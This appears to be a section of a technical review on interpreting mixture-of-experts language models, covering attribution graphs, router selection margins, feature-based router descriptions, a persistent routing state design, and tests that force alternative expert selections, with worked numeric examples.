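The scores discussed so far treat each component separately. An attribution graph instead shows how components influence one another on the way to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses such graphs to study dense Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". Its graph includes features that represent "accountant", which activate other features that promote "an". Turning off features like these made the model less likely to write "an" on prompts of this kind, so the model was using something shown in the graph.

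The first step in building the graph is to approximate each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a separately trained network that represents the original's output as a sum of a small number of features. The input tokens, active features and output logits become the nodes. Each edge measures how much one node directly increases another. If one feature influences another through a third, that influence appears as two edges.

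These direct effects add up exactly only if everything between two features is linear, which attention and normalisation are not. The graph therefore freezes part of each:

- It keeps the attention weights at their values in the original run, so each head's output becomes a fixed weighted sum.
- It keeps the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream, so normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant.

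With both frozen, the route from one feature to another is a single matrix $M$. Suppose source feature $s$ has activation $z_s$ and writes in direction $d_s$, and target feature $t$ reads from direction $e_t$. The edge is then

$$z_s\,(e_t \cdot M d_s)$$

Hanna and Ameisen state that the edges are exact given the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing those quantities, an omission they say is often acceptable in practice.

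Frozen attention therefore has the same limitation as fixed routing. It shows what a token received from the tokens it attended to, but not why it attended to them, just as fixed routing shows what an expert contributed but not why the router selected it. Unlike routing, though, attention can be unfrozen. Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.0 and 0.9. Reading only from the first would change the logit difference by +2, and reading only from the second would change it by −3. The softmax gives them weights of 0.525 and 0.475. If the second score rises by 0.11, the head's contribution changes by −0.14, and the gradient predicts this almost exactly.

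Now suppose these are the scores and effects of two experts, and the layer runs only the one with the higher score, at full weight. The same rise in the second score then changes the layer's contribution from +2 to −3, a difference of −5, while the gradient predicts no change.

Kramár and colleagues showed that attention gradients can also be badly misleading when one weight is close to 1, so unfreezing attention isn't always enough. But the gradient usually contains some information about why a head attended where it did. It contains none about why the router selected an expert, so a gradient-based graph would be identical whether or not the researcher froze the selections.

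Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made a preliminary attempt at attribution graphs for mixture-of-experts models, using neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. They built graphs of Gemma4-26B-A4B for 23 short prompts covering code, arithmetic, factual recall and other tasks, then added up the influence of each expert's neurons in each layer.

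The two most influential routed experts (those the router has to select) in a layer typically accounted for more than half of the influence that passed through routed experts. In most layers, though, the shared expert had at least as much influence as all the routed experts combined. No routed experts appeared in the last five of the model's 30 layers, because the pruning step that removes unimportant nodes had removed all their neurons.

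Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know whether the low influence of routed experts reflects a problem with attribution graphs or whether these experts really matter less in some layers. Pruning is a more likely reason that they disappear near the end of the model than the missing selection effect. It evaluates neurons one at a time, so it could remove many small contributions that add up to a large one. The missing selection effect probably isn't the main reason, because few layers remain in which a changed selection could have consequences, and the graph should still capture what the selected experts add directly to the logits.

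Replacing routed experts in those layers and measuring the effect would help settle the matter. Xu and colleagues replaced them in layer 25, the first of the five, but their averages combine it with two earlier layers.

Using transcoder features as nodes wouldn't recover the selection either. A transcoder trained on a whole mixture-of-experts layer learns to predict the layer's output from its input, so its features have to reproduce the combined effect of the router and the experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one on a layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and its features matched only 26% of the layer's 131,584 neurons. Even a perfect transcoder would show which inputs lead to which outputs, but not which expert ran or which one it displaced.

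### What the scores leave out

An expert that the router nearly selected gets a score of zero from Li and colleagues' formula, Gated-LPI and direct logit attribution, and its neurons don't appear in an attribution graph. All of these methods would need the expert's output to do better, and the model never computed it.

These methods also give little or no credit to an earlier component that acts by changing which experts are selected. Suppose that in the four-expert layer, an attention head raises expert 2's router score from 0.8 to 1.0 and does nothing else. Without the head, expert 3 would have taken the last place with its score of 0.9, and the layer would have added 0 to the logit difference instead of 1.27. The head is responsible for the entire 1.27, but gradient times input gives it only 0.04, its effect through the gate weights of experts 1 and 2. Li and colleagues' score for attention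 gives it zero because the head's output doesn't affect the answer directly.

Li and colleagues may have found a real head of this kind by intervening. Suppressing one head in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE cut the average gate probability of the top four experts by 54% and the mean reciprocal rank by 29%. They then forced a particular expert in layer 20 to run, which brought performance to 85% of its original level. If the head was still suppressed, as the paper implies, forcing the expert recovered about half of the loss. This suggests the head matters partly through its effect on the router. But they don't report what happens when they force a different expert, or whether suppressing the head had removed the forced expert from the selection.

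They also used integrated gradients to trace expert activations back to attention heads, and reported that 28% of the attribution led to specific heads. Their example path runs from a head in layer 22 to an expert in layer 21, which is impossible because a later layer can't influence an earlier one in the same run.

Comparing two prompts neuron by neuron is a further problem. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* studies pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In the dense models it covers, a feed-forward neuron's activation is usually the product of a gate $g$ and a value $u$. The paper splits the difference between the two sentences into a part due to each:

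$$\Delta(g\,u) = \bar{u}\,\Delta g + \bar{g}\,\Delta u$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the sentences and a bar means their average. (The gate is the one inside the network, not an expert's gate weight.) The formula needs the same neuron's activation on both sentences, but the router may send them to different experts, so the paper reports that the split is undefined for mixture-of-experts models.

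Running both experts on both sentences would supply the missing activations, but there would still be more than one way to divide the difference between the change of input and the change of expert. Suppose expert 5 adds 0.8 on the first sentence and would have added 0.7 on the second, while expert 9 adds 0.3 on the second and would have added 0.35 on the first. The difference to explain is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If we change the input first and then the expert, the input accounts for 0.1 and the expert for 0.4. If we change the expert first, the expert accounts for 0.45 and the input for 0.05.

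Mismatched experts might also distort comparisons of whole layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measures how far each layer's feed-forward contribution separates true from false sentences along a "truth direction". At the layer where this direction is easiest to read, the measure was between −0.41 and −1.43 in seven dense models. In two Granite mixture-of-experts models, it was +0.47 and −0.58. The paper suggests that routing explains the deviation, since attention behaved much as it did in the dense models, but it doesn't test this. The evidence for a deviation is also weak, because only the first Granite value falls outside the dense range. A simple first test would be to count how many experts each true sentence shares with its false counterpart.

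### Routing does not explain everything either

A perfect account of the selections would still leave much of the model's behaviour unexplained, because the same expert can do different things on different inputs. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured this in six models with text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code. They score a neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream over a body of text:

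$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

In this formula, $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation on token $t$, $w$ is the vector it writes, and $g(t)$ is its expert's gate weight, which is zero when the expert doesn't run.

Zhou and colleagues took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. They also found that the models depend on these neurons to answer correctly, which the size of a neuron's output doesn't show by itself. Zeroing the top 10% for general chat text reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on WinoGrande, a two-choice reasoning test, from 70% to 51%, about chance. Removing the same number of neurons that their method ranked as least important left the score at 72%.

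Routing alone cannot explain the low overlap between different kinds of text. The router could lower the overlap by sending medical text to one set of experts and code to another, so Zhou and colleagues calculated how low the overlap could be if routing were the only difference. For Qwen3-30B-A3B this bound was 29%, and the actual overlap was 16%. The overlap was below the bound in all six models and at all four of the cut-offs they tried. The neurons must therefore also respond differently to different kinds of text when their experts run.

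Routing still accounts for part of the pattern. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens each expert received, the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap shrank from 50 to 28 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but only from 43 to 40 in Qwen1.5-MoE. The adjustment corrects for how often the router selects an expert but not for which tokens it sends there, so some of the remaining gap may come from routing.

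## Attributing the router's scores to earlier parts of the model

The choice of experts has no useful gradient, but the router scores that determine it change continuously with the router's input. The simplest workaround is therefore to attribute the scores instead of the choice.

### The selection margin

A single score isn't enough, because an expert runs only if its score beats enough of the others. The quantity to attribute is the selection margin:

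$$m_i = z_i - \tau_i$$

Here $z_i$ is expert $i$'s router score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th largest score among the other experts. The expert runs if its margin, $z_i - \tau_i$, is positive. In the layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0 and $k = 2$, expert 2's margin is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and expert 3's is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. Expert 2's rival is expert 3, whose score is the threshold expert 2 must exceed.

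The margin splits into contributions because the residual stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The router usually reads a normalised copy of this sum, a step that the formula in the first section left out. The normalisation divides the residual stream by its root mean square, $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, collected in $\gamma$. If $v_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added, $w_i$ is expert $i$'s row of the router matrix and $r$ is the rival, then

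$$m_i = \sum_c \frac{(w_i - w_r)\cdot(\gamma \odot v_c)}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

Each term is a dot product of vectors from the original run, so computing it doesn't require backpropagation. Anything that raises both experts' scores by the same amount cancels out.

DeepSeek-V3's router needs a different margin because it adds a bias to the sigmoid of each expert's score and ranks experts by the sum. The sigmoid isn't linear, so the margin no longer splits exactly into contributions from earlier parts of the model. But a bias that lifts one expert above another now appears in the margin as a separate contribution, which it never does in the gradient of the model's output.

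### Contributions are not shares of responsibility

Suppose expert 2's lead of 0.1 over expert 3 is the sum of +0.5 from the embedding, −0.7 from an attention head and +0.3 from an expert in an earlier layer. We can remove one contribution at a time and keep the others fixed.

| Contribution removed | New margin | Expert that runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2 |
| Embedding (+0.5) | −0.4 | 3 |
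| Attention head (−0.7) | 0.8 | 2 |
| Earlier expert (+0.3) | −0.2 | 3 |

The embedding contributed more than the earlier expert, but expert 2 would have lost its place if either one had been removed. Dividing their contributions by the margin would assign 500% of the responsibility to the embedding and 300% to the earlier expert, which makes no sense.

Now suppose the head had contributed −0.2 instead, which makes the margin 0.6. Removing the embedding's contribution leaves 0.1 and removing the earlier expert's leaves 0.3, so the router still selects expert 2 in both cases. It drops expert 2 only if both are removed. The two contributions are unchanged, but neither is now necessary by itself. A component's contribution shows how far it moved the margin, but whether that decided the choice also depends on all the other contributions.

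### Describing what a router responds to

A contribution from "an attention head in layer 9" is exact but doesn't describe anything in the text. Lasy and colleagues attribute the margin to sparse autoencoder features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions out of a large set. These directions are its features, and many of them are active on text with a describable pattern, such as names of electronic components. If feature $f$ has activation $a_f$ and direction $d_f$, its attribution is

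$$c_{if} = a_f\,d_f\cdot\nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Removing the feature would change the margin by about $-c_{if}$. If the feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.15 to expert 2's lead over expert 3, its attribution is 0.3, and removing it would lower a margin of 0.1 to −0.2.

This formula applies to a single token. RouterInterp, the full method, uses it to describe what an expert responds to in general. For each feature, it averages the positive attributions over tokens that went to the expert and subtracts the average over tokens that didn't. It assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the 45 highest-scoring features per expert. For each of these features, a language model then reads passages where the feature was active, some where the expert ran and some where it didn't. From these it writes a description of when the router selects the expert.

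Lasy and colleagues compared this margin-based way of choosing features with two simpler ones. One picks features that are more active when the expert runs, and the other picks those whose directions are closest to the expert's row of the router matrix. They trained classifiers to predict the expert's selection from only the chosen features, using five layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that selects 4 of 32 experts. The margin-based method did best at every number of features. Picking by activation came closest, and all three methods performed similarly with many features. Matching directions did worst with few features, probably because it ignores how often a feature is active and which other expert the chosen one must outscore.

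The classifiers predicted routing fairly well when given all the active features. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each expert. F1 combines the share of predicted selections that were right with the share of real selections that the classifier found.

| Information used to predict routing | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
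| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest entries of the residual stream | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Largest principal components | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Although the router is itself a linear map, two things limit how well linear classifiers can predict its choices. Each classifier uses a fixed threshold for its expert, while the real threshold depends on the other experts' scores for that token. The autoencoders also read the residual stream before the layer's attention, whereas a router normally reads it afterwards, so their features can't include anything that this attention layer brings in from other tokens.

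The written descriptions are less accurate. In the test, a second language model used a description to pick matching passages from a set of 100, of which 15 contained tokens for that expert. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Of the two baselines, lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and Herbst and colleagues' descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.31. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. In one gpt-oss-20b setting, 47% of the passages the model picked were correct, and it found 64% of the correct passages.

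The improvement over token lists on gpt-oss-20b is about 65% in the October 2026 version of the paper. Lasy and colleagues reported 57% in their conference abstract.

Most of the improvement seems to come from grouping the evidence by feature. Without it, when the language model read whole passages that the router had sent to the expert, its descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. All of these tests measure prediction, and none removes a feature from the model to check whether the selection changes.

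### Many unrelated patterns per expert

Experts are hard to summarise because a single expert can handle several kinds of text. RouterInterp describes one in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b that runs on words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and the names of electronic components such as diodes.

To see how typical this is, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features for each expert and grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give an average of 16.6, and they argue that an expert devoted to one coherent subject would give 1.

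This is good evidence against the idea that each expert has a single subject, but 1 is too strict a prediction. With 50 clusters, an expert devoted to medicine could easily cover several, such as anatomy, drugs and injuries. The random figure also assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it, making the experts look closer to random.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why an expert handles a mixture of unrelated patterns. Unrelated patterns rarely occur together, so they can share an expert's neurons without interfering much. Load balancing could also contribute, because if a training batch covers only a few subjects, spreading its tokens evenly across experts splits each subject among many of them. The second reason looks doubtful for OLMoE, because its batches contain 4 million tokens and so probably cover many subjects.

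The mixture also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that an expert uses different neurons for different kinds of text. So an explanation of why the router chose an expert for one token may not apply when it chooses the same expert for another.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

Lasy and colleagues note that their attribution leaves out whatever part of the residual stream the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. That part could determine which of two experts with similar scores the router selects, but it would not appear in the explanation.

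They report that routing prediction is worse where reconstruction is worse. Their main example is layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b. There, the larger of two feature budgets left 19% of the variance unexplained, the most of any layer tested, and the routing prediction score was only 0.44. This was also the only layer where the largest entries of the residual stream predicted routing better than the features did.

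The other layers don't show the same pattern. In layer 4, the autoencoder left only 4% of the variance unexplained, the least of the five layers, but prediction scored 0.57, the second-lowest score. In layer 20, the autoencoder left 12% unexplained and prediction scored 0.79. Across the five layers, the correlation between unexplained variance and prediction score is weak (about −0.3). The variance that an autoencoder misses isn't necessarily the part that the router uses, though reconstruction quality may well matter.

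### Which components influence later routers

In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split router scores among the model's components. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied factual recall.) They first split each score among the embedding, attention layers and mixture-of-experts layers, as in the sum above. They then split each attention layer's contribution among its heads, and each head's contribution among the tokens it read from. They also split each mixture-of-experts layer's contribution among the experts that ran.

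Instead of one expert's margin, they measure a component's influence on a whole layer. If the component contributes $s_n$ to the score of expert $n$, its influence is the variance over the layer's $N$ experts:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(s_n - \bar{s})^2$$

A component that adds the same amount to every score has zero variance and can't change the selection. But a component with a large variance doesn't necessarily change it either. In the four-expert layer, suppose one component contributed −1.5 to expert 4 and nothing to the others. Its variance is 0.42, but removing it would only raise expert 4's score from −1.0 to 0.5, which is too low to be selected. Suppose another component contributed +0.2 to expert 2 and nothing to the others, for a variance of 0.0075. Removing it would lower expert 2's score to 0.8, and expert 3 would take its place.

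Li and colleagues applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using the first 32 tokens of up to 5,000 web texts. In OLMoE, the embedding strongly influences the first two routers, but its influence then falls quickly. Attention layers mostly influence nearby routers. From about the fifth layer on, the outputs of earlier mixture-of-experts layers usually influence routers most, and some of that influence lasts through much of the model.

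A few experts account for much of this. In OLMoE, the influence of expert 9 in layer 1 (counting from 0) is greatest around layer 6 and peaks again around layer 10. The influence of expert 30 in layer 2 grows until the last layer. A router may therefore select an expert largely because of what another expert output many layers earlier.

To check the variance measure, Li and colleagues set the score contributions of each layer-1 expert to zero and counted how many places the top eight experts moved in the rankings at layers 5, 10 and 15. Removing expert 9 moved them far more than removing any other expert. Across experts, variance and movement had a rank correlation of 0.58 to 0.71, so variance is a reasonable guide to which components reorder the scores. However, the test doesn't count changed selections, because an expert that moves from first place to third is still selected.

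### Normalisation and changing rivals

Li and colleagues keep the normalisation divisor, $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, at its original value, although removing a component would change it. The divisor is a single positive number that applies to every expert's score, so a different divisor can change the size of the margin but not its sign. In the invented case, removing the embedding gives a margin of −0.4. If removing it also halved the divisor, the margin would be −0.8, and expert 3 would run either way. This argument fails if the router adds a bias to each score after normalisation, because the divisor doesn't apply to the bias.

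Letting the gradient pass through the normalisation causes a different problem. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves its normalised copy almost unchanged, so the margin has a slope of about zero in that direction. If we then score each component by gradient times input, the scores add up to about zero, whatever the margin is. A component's score becomes

$$c'_c = c_c - m_i\,\frac{v_c\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

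where $c_c$ is its contribution with the divisor held fixed. The fraction is the component's share of the residual stream's squared length. For a component with a share of one fifth, the two versions differ by 0.02 when the margin is 0.1, but by 0.6 when the margin is 3. The choice of version therefore matters most for experts that won easily.

A change of rival is more serious because it can make an attribution miss the component that determined the selection. Suppose expert 4's score is 0.7 instead of −1.0, and an attention head contributed −0.5 to it and nothing to the other scores. Expert 2's rival is still expert 3, so the head contributes nothing to expert 2's margin. But without the head, expert 4 would have scored 1.2 and taken expert 2's place. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution doesn't account for this.

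If we know the head's contribution to every expert's score, we can subtract those contributions and apply the top-k rule again, as Xu and colleagues' simplified model does at later routers. For a router without biases, this gives the exact selection that would result if we removed the head's vector from the router's input and changed nothing else.

Integrated gradients would also work here. As we gradually remove the head's −0.5, the margin stays at 0.1 until expert 4 overtakes expert 3, then falls steadily to −0.2. It never jumps, so the slopes add up to the full change of −0.3. Attributing a margin to the router's input therefore avoids the problem with attributing the model's output, where gradients miss the jumps and completeness fails.

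### The same gap at earlier routers

The jumps return when we attribute the margin to anything before an earlier router. In the invented case, +0.3 of expert 2's margin came from an expert in an earlier layer. Suppose this expert, expert 7, ran only because a head further back put it slightly ahead of expert 8, which would have contributed −0.1. Without that head, expert 8 would have replaced expert 7, the later margin would have been 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, and expert 2 wouldn't have run. But the head may contribute nothing directly to expert 2's margin.

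We could apply the same method to expert 7's margin and find the head there, but the two sets of contributions don't combine into one. Weakening the head slightly doesn't change which earlier expert runs. Weakening it past some point does, and the later margin then drops by 0.4 all at once. Tracing a choice back through the model therefore requires testing, at each earlier router, whether the selection changes and what the replacement expert would have written. Mixture-of-experts outputs are often the largest influence on later routers, so this complication isn't rare.

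Li and colleagues found a possible example in OLMoE. Expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 both have an unusually large influence on later routers. When they set expert 9's output to zero and let the model continue, the influence of both layers largely disappeared. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14. A direct decomposition at layer 10 would attribute expert 14's contribution entirely to expert 14, even if expert 9 brought it about. Li and colleagues don't report whether the router stopped selecting expert 14, which would be an expert switch, or whether expert 14 still ran with a different output.

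In another of their tests, replacing the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, the tenth or even the last had little effect on how strongly each layer influenced later routers, averaged over many texts. This doesn't show that switches hardly matter, because the average can stay the same while individual selections change, as they did after most of Xu and colleagues' joint replacements.

### A router that keeps a record

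Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, change the architecture to make part of this history easier to trace. Their design, SA-MoE, gives each token a second running vector $s$, which only the routers read. The router scores at layer $\ell$ become

$$z_\ell = W_x^\ell\,x_\ell + W_s^\ell\,s_\ell$$

After each layer, the model adds a learned update to $s$ and clips every entry to the range from −5 to 5. Write $\Delta s_\ell$ for the change that remains after clipping. Since $s$ starts at zero, its value at layer $L$ is the sum of all earlier changes, so its contribution to expert $a$'s lead over expert $b$ splits exactly:

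$$(W_{s,a}^L - W_{s,b}^L)\cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell<L}(W_{s,a}^L - W_{s,b}^L)\cdot\Delta s_\ell$$

Javat and Kazakov call this list of contributions the routing ledger. It covers only what reaches the router through $s$ and leaves out the residual stream's influence on the scores.

They built models of about 1.4 billion parameters from two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M, and trained three copies of each design. The additional vector increased computation by less than 1% and barely changed perplexity, but its effect on Gemma's benchmark scores was too uncertain to rule out a small loss. The trained routers depended heavily on the vector. Removing its contribution from a router changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2 models and 69.9% in the Gemma models. Updates before the most recent one accounted for more than 90% of the ledger's total, ignoring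 signs.

The information in the vector is also available elsewhere. Classifiers predicted later routing from the vector with 81% accuracy in SmolLM2 and 77% in Gemma, and from a 128-dimensional summary of the same models' residual stream with 83% and 84%. The design's advantage is that nobody has to train a classifier to find the record.

Javat and Kazakov also tested whether the ledger predicts the effect of removing an update. They removed one update at a time for a token, let the rest of the model run normally, and measured how much the second-ranked expert's lead over the third changed. They did this for every earlier update at 96 routing decisions in each of two models. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects.

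| Score for each update | SmolLM2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the update | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Routing ledger | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times update | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The ledger records the original run exactly, but it predicts the effects of removal less accurately than an approximate gradient does. Clipping may be one reason. Suppose ten updates would each add 0.8 to one entry of $s$ if there were no clipping. The entry reaches its limit of 5 at the seventh update, so the last three add nothing. The ledger assigns 0.8 to the first update, but the other nine would bring the entry to 5 without it. The gradient is zero here, which correctly predicts that removing the first update has no effect. In one SmolLM2 checkpoint, about a third of the entries at one layer were at the limit.

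The gradient also includes how an update affects gate weights in the intervening layers, which changes the residual stream and later updates, but it holds those layers' expert selections fixed. Its high rank correlations suggest that expert switches didn't greatly change the order of the effects in these models, but they don't show whether the predicted sizes were right.

In the same experiment, Javat and Kazakov also tested Li and colleagues' decomposition on ordinary mixture-of-experts models that they had trained in the same way. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects in SmolLM2 and 0.62 in Gemma, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 for gradient times component. These results show that a researcher can recover much of this information from an ordinary model. They don't show which architecture is easier to explain, because removing an update to $s$ and removing a component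 of the residual stream are different interventions.

In all these tests, the margin compares the same two experts before and after the intervention. If the router selects a third expert instead, the margin may hardly change even though the selection has. Javat and Kazakov record changes in the selected pair separately.

### Why an expert ran and what its running changed

The router's margin for an expert does not measure how much that expert affects the answer, which can be very little at a wide margin or decisive at a narrow one. In the four-expert layer, expert 2's margin is 0.1, and the same components contribute the same amounts to it, whether expert 3 would have cancelled the layer's effect on the logit difference or matched expert 2's output.

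In Javat and Kazakov's experiments, undoing the update with the largest ledger score changed one expert's lead over the other by an average of 0.28 in SmolLM2 and 0.43 in Gemma, but had little effect on the model's next-token predictions. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical, was 0.0016 in SmolLM2 and 0.016 in Gemma.

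People who remove experts to shrink a model often choose them by routing statistics, such as how often an expert runs or how large its gate weights are. *From Observation to Intervention* tested whether these statistics predict an expert's measured importance in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of them did in any of the three models. The statistics are averages over many tokens, not margins, so this isn't a direct test of margin attribution, but it does make it risky to treat anything the router computes as a measure of what an expert does.

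RouterInterp's descriptions have the same limitation. They list the patterns that lead the router to an expert, but Lasy and colleagues leave open whether an expert's tokens have similar content or merely need similar processing. The expert that runs on both bruises and diodes might apply one operation to both or two unrelated ones, and its router scores would be the same either way.

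## Testing routing choices by running other routes

The most direct way to measure the effect of an expert selection is to force a different one, run the model again and subtract one output from the other. This is activation patching applied to the choice of experts. It needs no gradient, so it can measure abrupt changes in the output as easily as gradual ones.

The drawback is that there are too many alternative routes to test them all. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, which allows about 1.4 trillion selections for one token at one layer. At 0.07 seconds per run, the speed that Xu and colleagues measured on Qwen3.6, trying them all would take about 3,000 years. There are only 960 ways to replace a single expert, but about 200,000 ways to replace two. Every study therefore tries a small sample, and the results depend on how the researchers choose it.

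### Setting up the test

Forcing a different selection first requires choosing which expert to remove and what, if anything, to replace it with. The highest-scoring unselected expert is closest to what the router might have done, while a random expert is a harsher test. Removing an expert without replacing it leaves the layer with fewer active experts than it had in training.

The gate weights then need new values, and the rule for computing them can reverse the result. In the layer with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, experts 1 and 2 run and add 1.27 to the logit difference. Suppose that expert 4, at full weight, would add 6. If it replaces expert 2 and the model recomputes the weights from the router scores, expert 4 gets a weight of only 0.05 because its score is low. The layer then adds 1.24, so the replacement looks slightly harmful. If expert 4 is instead given expert 2's weight of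 0.27, the layer adds 2.35 and the replacement looks very useful.

Using a different weighting rule from the one in training can also break the model. In OLMoE, the weights of the selected experts sum to less than one. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports that cutting OLMoE from eight experts per layer to two raises perplexity from 10.9 to 55.7 under the original rule. If the weights are also rescaled to sum to one, perplexity rises to 105,420, presumably because each layer then adds a much larger vector than later layers received in training.

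When a layer's route is replaced, later layers can either select experts again or keep their original ones. Xu and colleagues tested their replacements both ways. This choice doesn't arise at the last layer because no router follows it.

The researcher also has to choose which output to measure. A selection that makes the next word more likely could make later words less likely, so measuring the next word's probability can give a different result from measuring the loss over a whole passage.

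### Other selections for the same token

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether routers choose experts well. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 100 difficult competition problems and kept only solutions with the correct final answer. For each token in these solutions, they measured the probability the model gave that token under the router's own selection of experts and under 32 alternative selections of the same size.

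Yoon and colleagues drew each alternative route by taking the 32 experts with the highest router scores, adding random noise to each score and keeping the top eight. The alternatives therefore still favour experts that the router scored highly. The model recomputed the gate weights for each alternative. They then grouped the tokens by the average probability under the alternatives: above 90% ("confident"), from 50% to 90% ("ambiguous"), and 50% or less ("fragile"). The results below are for the last layer.

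| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's selection is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Router's selection is in the top ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Token's probability, router's selection | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Token's probability, best selection | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router's choices align well with how useful the experts are on confident tokens but are uninformative on fragile ones, where a better set of the same number of experts exists but the router doesn't select it.

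The 20-point gap on fragile tokens is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the best alternative was picked after all 32 had been tested. Suppose changing the selection moved the token's probability up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 32 random draws is usually about two standard deviations above the average, so the best alternative would look about 20 points better even if the router had no way of doing better on average.

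The router's selection gives about the same probability as the average alternative, so taking the exact top eight experts is hardly better than taking a noisy version of that set. The scores may still be useful, because the alternatives were also drawn from experts that the router scored highly.

By chance, the router's selection would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. On fragile tokens, it is the best less often than chance would predict and in the top ten slightly more often. We would expect this pattern if the router's selection lies near the centre of the alternatives.

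The contrast between a gap of 0.2 points and one of 20 also depends heavily on the choice of output, because probabilities near 100% have little room to rise. Converting the averages in the table to log-odds, the scale on which logit differences are measured, gives a gap of roughly 0.7 on confident tokens, a figure very sensitive to rounding, and 0.8 on fragile ones. The selection may therefore affect the model's scores about as much on confident tokens, where the change is too small to matter. The rankings are the same on either scale.

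A route that gives the written token a higher probability also may not be better. If a solution could continue equally well with "so" or "thus" and the model happened to write "thus", a selection that favours "thus" isn't an improvement. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the model wrote a token by chance.

A similar pattern appeared in two earlier layers, on other benchmarks and in three other models. On fragile tokens, the best alternative beat the router's selection by 12 points in gpt-oss-20b, 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 21 in OLMoE. But the general conclusion fits some models better than others. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router made the best choice on only 4.6% of confident tokens. OLMoE's router made the best choice on 6.4% of fragile tokens, about twice the chance rate, and its choice ranked in the top ten on 59% of them, so its scores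 carry some information there.

### Retraining only the last router

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether a router could learn to make better choices while every expert stayed the same. They retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. For each token that the model predicted poorly, they sampled alternative selections as before and kept the best one if it beat the router's choice. The loss for that token is equivalent to

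$$\ell = -\Delta\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{better only}} \delta_e \;-\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{current only}} \delta_e\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\delta_e$ is the change in expert $e$'s score from its value under the original router, $\Delta$ is the improvement in prediction loss, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the scores of experts that appear only in the better selection and lowers the scores of those that appear only in the current one, while the terms for experts in both selections cancel out.

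The retrained models chose experts as usual, without any search. On 90 competition problems, both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. Yoon and colleagues fairly describe this as a minimal check that changing the router can correct some of the error. Their uncertainty bands account for randomness in the attempts but not for the choice of problems, and they trained each model only once. They also don't compare the result with ordinary training of the same router on the same solutions, so the gain might come from training on correct solutions rather than from comparing expert selections.

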